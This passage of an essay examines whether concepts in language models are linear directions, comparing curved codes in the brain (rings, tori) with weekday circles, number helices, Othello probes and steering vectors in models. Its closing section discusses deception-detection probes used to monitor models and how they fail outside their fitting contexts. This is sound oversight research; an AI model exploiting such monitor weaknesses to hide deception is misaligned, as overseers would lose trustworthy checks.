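A language model could also resemble the brain closely because both represent the same simple variables strongly, even if they handle harder ones differently. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very much like one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

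Interventions remove only part of the bias. In the network that learned both features, Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the difference between the average patterns for a feature's two values. This reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, unless the added or subtracted amount was extremely large. They could do this for the hard feature because they already knew it existed. In a language model, researchers intervene on the directions their probes have found, so successful interventions can't show how many concepts the probes have missed.

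## Variables that the brain codes along curves

Some of the best-documented population codes in the brain are curved. Neuroscientists found several of them with methods that look for shapes in the data without assuming a linear code, which partly avoids the bias against finding nonlinear variables. Anyone who treats linear codes in the brain as a reason to expect linear concepts in language models has to take the curved codes into account too.

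### A ring and a torus

A head-direction cell fires most strongly when the animal faces one particular way, wherever the animal is. As the animal turns through a full circle, activity passes from cell to cell and returns to where it started, so the population's activity should trace a closed loop. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* tested this without using the animals' measured headings. It used Isomap, which measures distances along a cloud of data points instead of straight across it, and found that the activity of awake animals lay on a ring. The researchers treated the angle around the ring as a virtual heading, and the cells' tuning to it was equivalent to their tuning to the real heading. They could also compute a virtual heading during REM sleep, when it drifts without external input.

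Chaudhuri and colleagues studied the same system across waking and sleep in 2019. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) lists that study among several of low-dimensional systems in which linear methods make the recordings look distorted and higher-dimensional than they are.

A grid cell fires at many places on the floor, arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same module have similar patterns, shifted relative to one another. If an animal walks far enough in either of two directions, the module's activity returns to its starting state, so the module's possible states should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Theorists had predicted this from models called continuous attractor networks, in which the connections between cells confine their joint activity to a continuous set of patterns. A few dozen cells had been enough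 to show the ring, but showing the torus took many more.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022). They reduced one module's activity to its first six principal components, then plotted these in three dimensions with a nonlinear method. The plot looked like a torus. To test this statistically, they placed a ball around each data point in the six-dimensional space, grew the balls until they all overlapped, and recorded how long each hole lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these four features, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

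The torus persisted when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the hexagonal patterns. It also appeared in five of the modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In five modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing in the open arena better than the rat's physical position did. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports a torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. The cause of the torus is less settled than its existence. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that rhythmic neural activity plays a key role in making it appear.

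### Why ordinary tuning curves bend

De and Chaudhuri show that curvature follows from a kind of tuning that is much more common than rings and tori, which might be specific to navigation. Each neuron has a preferred value of some variable, and its response falls off on both sides in a bell curve. Neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge, to a place or to a number all behave roughly like this. Nearby values therefore activate mostly the same neurons, while distant values activate different ones. If tuning is narrow, going from 10 to 20 degrees changes the activity of one group of neurons and going from 100 to 110 changes the activity of another, so the cosine between the two changes in activity is zero, although both correspond to an increase of 10 degrees.

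De and Chaudhuri measure the bending by the number of straight axes needed to capture 95% of the variance in activity. For a variable on a circle, with bell curves of width σ (as a fraction of the circle), the number is approximately

$$L \approx \frac{0.44}{\sigma}$$

This gives about 2 axes for a width of 0.2, 6 for a width of 0.075 and 44 for a width of 0.01, although the variable is one-dimensional in every case. The number of axes grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a population broadly tuned to eight variables needs more than 600,000. The effect is mild for head-direction cells, which are broadly tuned to a single variable, but it should be large for rodent place cells, some of which respond in less than 1% of a large environment.

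A linear decoder can still easily use a code that needs many axes. When neurons are narrowly tuned, a weighted sum can give each value of the variable its own weight, much like a lookup table, and can therefore recover almost any smooth function of the variable. So a strongly curved code may pass every ordinary decoding test even though the direction for "more" of the variable changes along the curve.

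### Seven days on a circle

A smaller example separates what a curved code can and can't do. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day n at

$$x = \cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\qquad y = \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}$$

The two coordinates are linearly readable by construction. A weighted sum can also pick out any single day d, because

$$x\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7} + y\sin\frac{2\pi d}{7} = \cos\frac{2\pi(n-d)}{7}$$

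This weighted sum equals 1 on day d, 0.62 on the days before and after it, and less on the others, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out day d. A different weighted sum with a threshold can pick out the weekend. But none can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because a straight line can only cut off days that are next to one another. Of the 126 ways to select some but not all of the days, a line can produce 42.

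The day's number is not a linear function of position. The best weighted sum of x and y, plus a constant, explains 66% of its variance:

| Day | Number | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.0 |

The errors are largest for Monday and Sunday, which have the most different numbers but sit side by side on the circle.

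"One day later" is a rotation by a seventh of a turn:

$$x' = 0.62\,x - 0.78\,y,\qquad y' = 0.78\,x + 0.62\,y$$

Fixed weights can carry out this rotation, but adding a fixed vector can't. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in roughly the same direction as the step from Tuesday to Wednesday (cosine 0.62), but nearly opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday (cosine −0.90). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday's position gives a point 1.8 times as far from the centre as any day, and the nearest day is still Thursday. Engineers often average such steps to obtain a steering vector, but these seven steps average to exactly zero.

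A question such as "what day is b days after Monday?" is harder still, because the angle of rotation now depends on b. The cosine of the sum of two angles is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which requires multiplying a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other.

The circle is therefore consistent with the claim that a weighted sum can recover a variable, as long as the variable is a single day or a coordinate. But it rules out a constant direction for "one day later". Neither point shows whether the system uses the circle. Whether the circle refutes the claim that all concepts are directions depends on how strictly we read that claim. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in the sense of lying in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of lying along one line.

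A variable coded along a curve can still have directions that stay constant across contexts. The direction of "one day later" depends on the starting day, but replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" could move activity by the same vector in a recipe and in a contract.

### Days of the week in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for features that cannot be split, under any choice of axes, into parts that are independent or never active together. A circle meets this condition because one coordinate restricts the other. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and then grouped similar directions. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century all formed circles and ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on their tests. The researchers found few other features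 of this kind that they could interpret, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

For the interventions, the researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the activity at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activity. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having the circle isn't enough for the task.

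Researchers then asked whether the points between two days correspond to anything in the model's behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered models along fitted curves and reported that distances along a curve matched distances in behaviour. They concluded that engineers should look for the right geometry rather than the right direction.

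Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this smoothness depends on the layer at which one intervenes. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday ring near the output, its behaviour changed smoothly. At layer 2, where most of the model still had to process the change, steering hardly changed the behaviour near each day but changed it quickly in between. Small disturbances at layer 2 also affected later layers least when they were made near one of the seven days, as one would expect if the model had seven separate states.

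Gupta and colleagues also found nothing that the model stores between the days. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift Mistral's activity towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation with clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it equally far along the time-of-day direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Expressions of doubt, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly pulled activity towards the centre of the ring rather than around it to the other day.

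Their test on natural text most directly addresses whether directions stay constant across contexts. They took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted the points for all seven days together and hardly rotated them. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The vector from Monday to Tuesday therefore stays roughly the same from text to text, as the hypothesis requires, even though it differs from the vector from Tuesday to Wednesday.

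These results favour seven categories arranged in a circle over a continuous curve. The sensitivity test is the weakest evidence, because Gupta and colleagues traced much of its pattern to the model's scores for the weekday words, and it isn't certain that low sensitivity marks the states a model normally occupies. They also point out that days are discrete, so a continuous variable such as colour might behave differently.

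### Numbers on a helix

Language models can represent numbers periodically, even though numbers have no natural period. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a "generalized helix", a straight line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line encodes the number's size, the circle of period 10 its last digit, and the circle of period 2 whether it is odd or even. Adding ten moves activity along the line and a tenth of the way around the circle of period 100, but doesn't change its position on the other circles.

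To check that the models use this shape, they ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. For comparison, they inserted the real activity, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial with as many terms as the helix:

| Task | Real activity | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
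|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix did very well on addition and subtraction but worse than the principal components on the last three tasks, so the models probably store something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The circles without the line scored 6.83 on addition, so the line contributed little. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their angles, like turning the hand of a clock.

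*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about weekdays and months by ordinary addition rather than by turning a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. The weekday and month circles are present at the word for the starting day or month, but Feucht and colleagues could not find a circle for the answer at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. The answer's circle became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25.

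They tested this by transferring activity between prompts. Inserting activity from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Inserting activity from a question about months into a sum made the model answer with the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. In layer 18, 28 hidden units perform most of the computation, and silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These units fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and many of them multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other, as the formula for adding angles requires.

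So the model calculates with curves, but not with the circle that the calendar suggests. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues if later layers use the circle to identify the starting day and then convert that day into a number.

In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues compared another curved code, one for character counts, with the brain's place cells. De and Chaudhuri's argument would explain the resemblance. If each feature responds to a limited range of counts, as each place cell responds to a limited area, the code has to curve.

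### Was any of this predicted?

If we take all of neuroscience as a guide, and not just its linear findings, we should expect language models to have constant directions for categories they reuse across contexts and curves for continuous or periodic quantities. Grammatical number fits the first prediction, and the days of the week fit the second. This view is more plausible than expecting every concept to be a line.

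But hardly any of this was published before the results from models. The closest precedent is from 2023, when De and Chaudhuri asked why linear methods often work well on the brain if its codes are so curved. They suggested that regions which build generalizable representations may need fewer straight axes. They wrote this eight months before the first version of the paper by Engels and colleagues, but their conjecture was about brain regions, and they didn't extend it to kinds of variable or to language models. Engels and colleagues say that small networks trained on modular arithmetic inspired their test of the circles. Attractor theorists predicted the torus before anyone observed it, but their prediction was about grid cells.

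We can predict that language models code periodic variables along closed curves without evidence from the brain. In any system, the code must form a closed curve if neighbouring values have similar patterns of activity and no two values share a pattern. Evidence from the brain could still have helped explain what causes these curves in language models, but the causes seem to differ. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that the head-direction system may sustain its own activity patterns instead of simply filtering its inputs. A transformer has no feedback loops that could do this while it processes a token, and Feucht and colleagues attribute the circles in language models to the statistics of the training text.

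The prediction is less successful for continuous quantities that don't repeat. The linear representations that Lee and colleagues tabulate include the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. A linear probe can succeed on a curved code, so the probe results don't rule one out, but they don't support the prediction either. Language models do represent numbers along curves, as predicted, but the bell-shaped tuning of number neurons would not lead anyone to expect circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Those circles presumably come from the way people write numbers.

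The weekdays show how easily the rule can fit any result. The circle supports it because days are periodic, and the seven separate states and their constant arrangement also support it because days are categories that people mention in all sorts of contexts. To turn the rule into a prediction, someone would have to sort variables into the two groups and say how the groups should differ before examining a model. For a continuous variable such as hue, intermediate shades should fall between their neighbours in natural text, activity between two named colours should produce an intermediate answer, and equal changes of hue should point in different directions around the colour wheel.

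## How much the brain evidence adds to direct tests on models

Researchers can test directly whether a language model has a direction for some concept. They can read every number inside an open model, change any of them and run the same text again, which no neuroscientist can do with an animal. The brain evidence is therefore useful only for what it adds to tests that people have already run or could run.

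### The direct record

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists eleven papers with examples of linear representations, six with counterexamples, and one that studies when linear structure appears. These papers test different things. Sorting the results by the four claims that share the word "linear" gives roughly this picture:

| Claim | Cases that support it | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum recovers the variable | Sentiment, political leaning, latitude and longitude, Othello stones as "mine" or "yours" | Othello stones as black or white |
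| The direction is the same in every context | Gender, plurals and translation, in pairs of words | Part–whole pairs of words; several behaviours of chat assistants |
| The system uses the direction | Othello stones as "mine" or "yours"; a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet | Some facts that rarely appear in the training text |
| All concepts are like this | No set of examples could establish this | Days of the week; the position of a token in a small recurrent network |

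The first claim has the most support. Researchers have tested the second less often, although it matters most to an engineer who wants to monitor or steer a model. Most of the cases that support it concern single words at the last layer.

### What the Othello model keeps track of

The Othello model provides one of the most thorough direct tests. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on lists of legal moves, with no rules or mention of a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the model's activity but linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then relabelled the stones as "mine" or "yours", and linear probes succeeded. The table adds the nonlinear probes for comparison.

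| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the first layer tested | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so the linear probe for black and white started out no better than that.

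To test whether the model used the new directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every layer to represent a stone changing owner. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. The average was 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusted the activity until a nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear code for "my piece", even in a model with a single layer.

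Late in the game, however, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first decoded the whole board correctly. The interventions still worked there, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to compute legal moves and that only some of them need the full board. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but the model may also compute the output in ways that don't use it.

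Nothing in neuroscience would have led the researchers to try "mine" and "yours". These labels are natural because the rules of Othello treat the two players alike, so the model can apply the same rule on every turn. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". In their example, a network that computes gravity might store the square of the distance between two objects, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. It would then represent squared distance linearly, but not distance itself. Even someone certain that brains code things linearly would have to find out which things a model codes.

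### Common facts and rare ones

Linear structure in language models also depends on the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. They used OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, three open models whose training text is public. For each relation, they tried to replace everything the model does between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and the answer's vector o in the last layer with one linear map:

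$$o \approx W s + b$$

They estimated W from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affected o. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They called the share of successful edits the relation's causality.

Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training text. Its correlations with how often either appeared on its own were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. It made no difference how early in training a relation reached that number.

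We can estimate how often an answer appeared in a model's training text from the quality of the model's linear maps. A formula fitted on OLMo-7B did this for GPT-J, and its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases. A formula based on the model's confidence in its answers was that accurate in 42% of cases.

Stars and their constellations were an exception to the usual link between knowing a fact and representing it linearly. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. The model evidently had the information in a form that the linear map did not capture well.

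These are correlations, and rare relations may differ from common ones in other ways. A linear map is also a weaker condition than a constant direction, because W can rotate activity, as in the step from one weekday to the next. So high causality doesn't mean an engineer can change the answer by adding the same vector every time.

If frequency has a similar effect in brains, it limits what we can learn from animal experiments, because the animals usually see a few stimuli many hundreds of times. We would then learn mostly about the equivalent of common pairings, such as countries and their capitals, and little about rare ones, such as stars and their constellations.

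### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

In his study of steering vectors, Braun also measured how often they fail on individual questions. One set of questions is about impatience, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. He tested each behaviour's vector on 500 new questions.

Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of new questions across all 36 behaviours. The proportion ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. Steering can therefore have the intended effect on average but still fail on many individual questions.

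Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt styles had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

The linear separation reported in Braun's thesis could mislead readers. He fitted two kinds of linear classifier to tell the activity for the two answers apart, then plotted the same 1,000 examples he had fitted them to. Both classifiers separated the examples almost perfectly, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. The activity had 4,096 dimensions, so by Cover's result a flat boundary could have separated the examples however he had labelled them.

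Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) had already tested steering across contexts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They found that many vectors still worked when the prompt changed, but for several concepts a reasonable change of wording made the vectors fail. They also compared models and found that how well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the behaviour and the questions used for it, and less on the model.

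### Two reformulations from 2026

Lee and colleagues' definition makes claims about one feature in one model testable. Two other groups have tried to state a general theory that experiments could refute.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume the linear representation hypothesis and derive its consequences. In their setup, a model builds every activity vector from a fixed list of M directions and uses at most K of them for any one text. If the texts combine the directions in enough different ways, any shorter list that describes the activity exactly must use at least 2K directions for some texts.

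From a related theorem, they derive predictions about sparse autoencoders, the tools Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circles. If the model has a fixed list of features, autoencoders of different sizes or trained on different texts should agree on the most common ones. Many researchers believe instead that autoencoders find different features whenever their size or training data changes.

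Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction autoencoders had a close match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%.

This is a better test than collecting more examples because the predictions could have failed. But the two models turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison, and the result may not hold for models that write text. Finding the same direction repeatedly also doesn't show that the model uses it or rule out every curved arrangement. The seven weekdays, for example, could produce seven stable directions even if they lay on a circle.

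Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, think the hypothesis leaves out too much structure. If a model simply added up vectors for "actor", "see" and "chef", it could not distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". In their alternative, the model combines each word with its role in the sentence. Let f be the vector for a word and r the vector for a role, such as subject or object. The activity is then

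$$h = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\mathsf T}$$

where each term is a grid of numbers, one for every pairing of an entry in f with an entry in r. A final linear map turns the grid into the model's activity vector.

This structure predicts when a direction should stay constant. Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" changes h by

$$(f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}})\, r_{\text{subject}}^{\mathsf T}$$

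The verb and object don't appear in this expression, so the direction is the same whatever they are. Making the same substitution in the object changes h along a different direction. Before the final linear map, the cosine between the two directions equals the cosine between the two role vectors. If that cosine is 0.3, a vector that changes "actors" to "linguists" in the subject will work poorly on the object. The separate directions that Chun and colleagues found for left and right results fit this pattern.

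Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to sentences with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They also used it to calculate how activity should change when a sentence's subject changes. Inserting the calculated activity affected the language models' answers almost exactly as much as inserting activity from a real sentence, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions.

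All the sentences had the same form, and the researchers specified the roles by hand, so it is unclear how well the account would work on ordinary text. The structure also includes the linear hypothesis as a special case, so most evidence for directions supports both. Choosing between them would require measuring the direction of the same word in several roles.

### Combining the evidence with likelihood ratios

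We can estimate what the brain evidence adds by using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. To update, we multiply the odds by the ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

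Our hypothesis is that a given model has a usable direction for a given concept, meaning one that works across the contexts an engineer cares about. The numbers here are invented for illustration. We start by giving the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true.

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has a usable direction for some variable, and we then learn that neuroscientists have reported a linear code for a similar variable in the brain. Such a report might be 60% likely if the model has the direction and 20% likely if it doesn't. That ratio of 3 would raise our estimate from 50% to 75%. But if neuroscientists mostly look for linear codes and publish the ones they find, a report is likely in either case. If the probabilities are 90% and 75%, the ratio is only 1.2, and our estimate rises to about 55%.

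A direct test that combines a probe with an intervention might succeed for 80% of concepts that have a usable direction and 8% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio would then be 10 for a success (80% to 8%) and about 0.22 for a failure (20% to 92%).

| Brain evidence | Before a direct test | After a successful test | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 91% | 18% |
| Discounted for reporting bias (ratio 1.2) | 55% | 92% | 21% |
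| Taken at face value (ratio 3) | 75% | 97% | 39% |

After a successful test, the discounted brain evidence adds about one percentage point. The discount matters because, as the last column shows, someone who takes the brain evidence at face value would still give the direction a 39% chance after a test that should have reduced it to about 18%.

A ratio of 10 is too high for many published tests. It should be much lower for a probe that works only on the kind of text used to fit it, or for an intervention that helps on average but shifts a third of the answers in the wrong direction. If a successful test has a ratio of 3, it raises a probability of 50% to 75%, and the discounted brain evidence raises that to 78%. The brain evidence adds more when the direct tests are weak, but a better direct test would add more than the brain evidence does.

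### When both fields make the same mistake

Multiplying 10 by 1.2 assumes that the results of the two kinds of study are independent of each other once we know whether a concept has a usable direction. This assumption fails if the same flaw in method misleads researchers in both fields.

Imagine a set of 2,000 concepts, of which 1,000 have a usable direction and 1,000 don't. With the discounted probabilities, 800 of the first group pass the direct test, and 90% of these, or 720, also have a favourable brain report. In the second group, 80 pass the direct test by mistake, and 75% of these, or 60, also have a favourable report if the two kinds of error are unrelated. The odds that a concept with both results has a usable direction are therefore 720 to 60, or 12 to 1, the same as multiplication gives.

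Now suppose that the 80 mistakes mostly involve concepts that look linear under the methods both fields use. If 72 of them have a favourable brain report, the odds are 720 to 72, or 10 to 1, the same as with the direct test alone, so the brain evidence adds nothing. If all 80 have one, the odds fall to 9 to 1, and the brain evidence slightly weakens the case.

Both fields could plausibly make the same mistakes because both often compare two clearly labelled groups while little else varies, and then fit a weighted sum. An intervention doesn't always correct the error. In the earlier example of French texts that were mostly legal, the measured direction for French also contained the direction for legal topics. Adding this direction could make the output more French, and the experimenter would count that as a success unless someone also checked the topic.

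Citing the article by Nastase and colleagues as brain evidence would also count the same evidence twice, because its claim about directions rests on research into models.

### Where the brain evidence is still useful

Brain evidence can help most when nobody has run a direct test, but even then it is seldom the best substitute. For a new model, results from older language models are a better guide, since Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that are easy or hard to steer in one model tend to be so in others. Brain evidence is more useful for a concept that nobody has tested in any model, such as a hidden rule the model must infer from feedback.

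Even then, the benefit is small. If a team has time to test 20 concepts and chooses ones for which neuroscientists have reported a linear code, it can expect to find about 11 usable directions using the discounted ratio, compared with 10 if it chooses at random.

Neuroscience is more useful for suggesting which shapes to look for. A researcher who knows about head-direction cells may try fitting a ring as well as a line. Grid cells suggest a less obvious shape, a torus, which might appear if a model had to track two periodic quantities at once, such as the month and the hour, and gave every combination its own state. The test that Gardner and colleagues used on grid cells could detect a torus without assuming any particular direction. The likelihood ratio for linear codes doesn't measure this benefit, because a list of possible shapes can be useful even if we don't know how common each one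 is.

Experimental controls carry over most easily, because they don't require brains and models to be alike. The held-out conditions and randomly placed clusters that Bernardi and colleagues used also work on a model's residual stream. They also compared correct trials with errors. A researcher could similarly test a probe in new contexts and compare its accuracy on questions the model answers correctly with its accuracy on those it gets wrong. A clear difference would suggest, but not prove, that the probe's direction affects the model's answer.

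### How over-reliance shows in practice

Researchers who try only linear methods may be relying too much on the analogy. Lee and colleagues list nearly forty papers that use the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method, but only eighteen that test it with examples, counterexamples or an analysis of when it holds. They point out that researchers who don't explore nonlinear methods can't rule out that those methods would have found more. Trying both kinds of method helped in the Othello work, where nonlinear probes showed that the model kept track of the board, which gave Nanda and colleagues a reason to look for a better set of labels.

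Another sign is a probe that nobody has tested outside the setting where it was fitted. A team may build a deception monitor from short role-playing dialogues, find that it is 98% accurate on new dialogues of the same kind, and then use it on a model that writes software. The belief that concepts have constant directions makes this step look safer than it is. Before using the monitor, the team should test it on whole kinds of conversation that were left out of the fitting, and should report the worst result as well as the average.

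The most dangerous mistake is to treat a probe's failure as evidence that the concept is absent. In the examples of the black and white stones and the constellations, a linear method did poorly although the model had the information. A linear probe for deception may perform at chance because the model lacks the concept, because the team chose the wrong layer or labels, or because the model codes deception along different directions in different situations. Before concluding that the concept is absent, the team should try other layers, other labels and a nonlinear probe, and run the same probes on a model with random weights. It should also check whether the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe failed to find.
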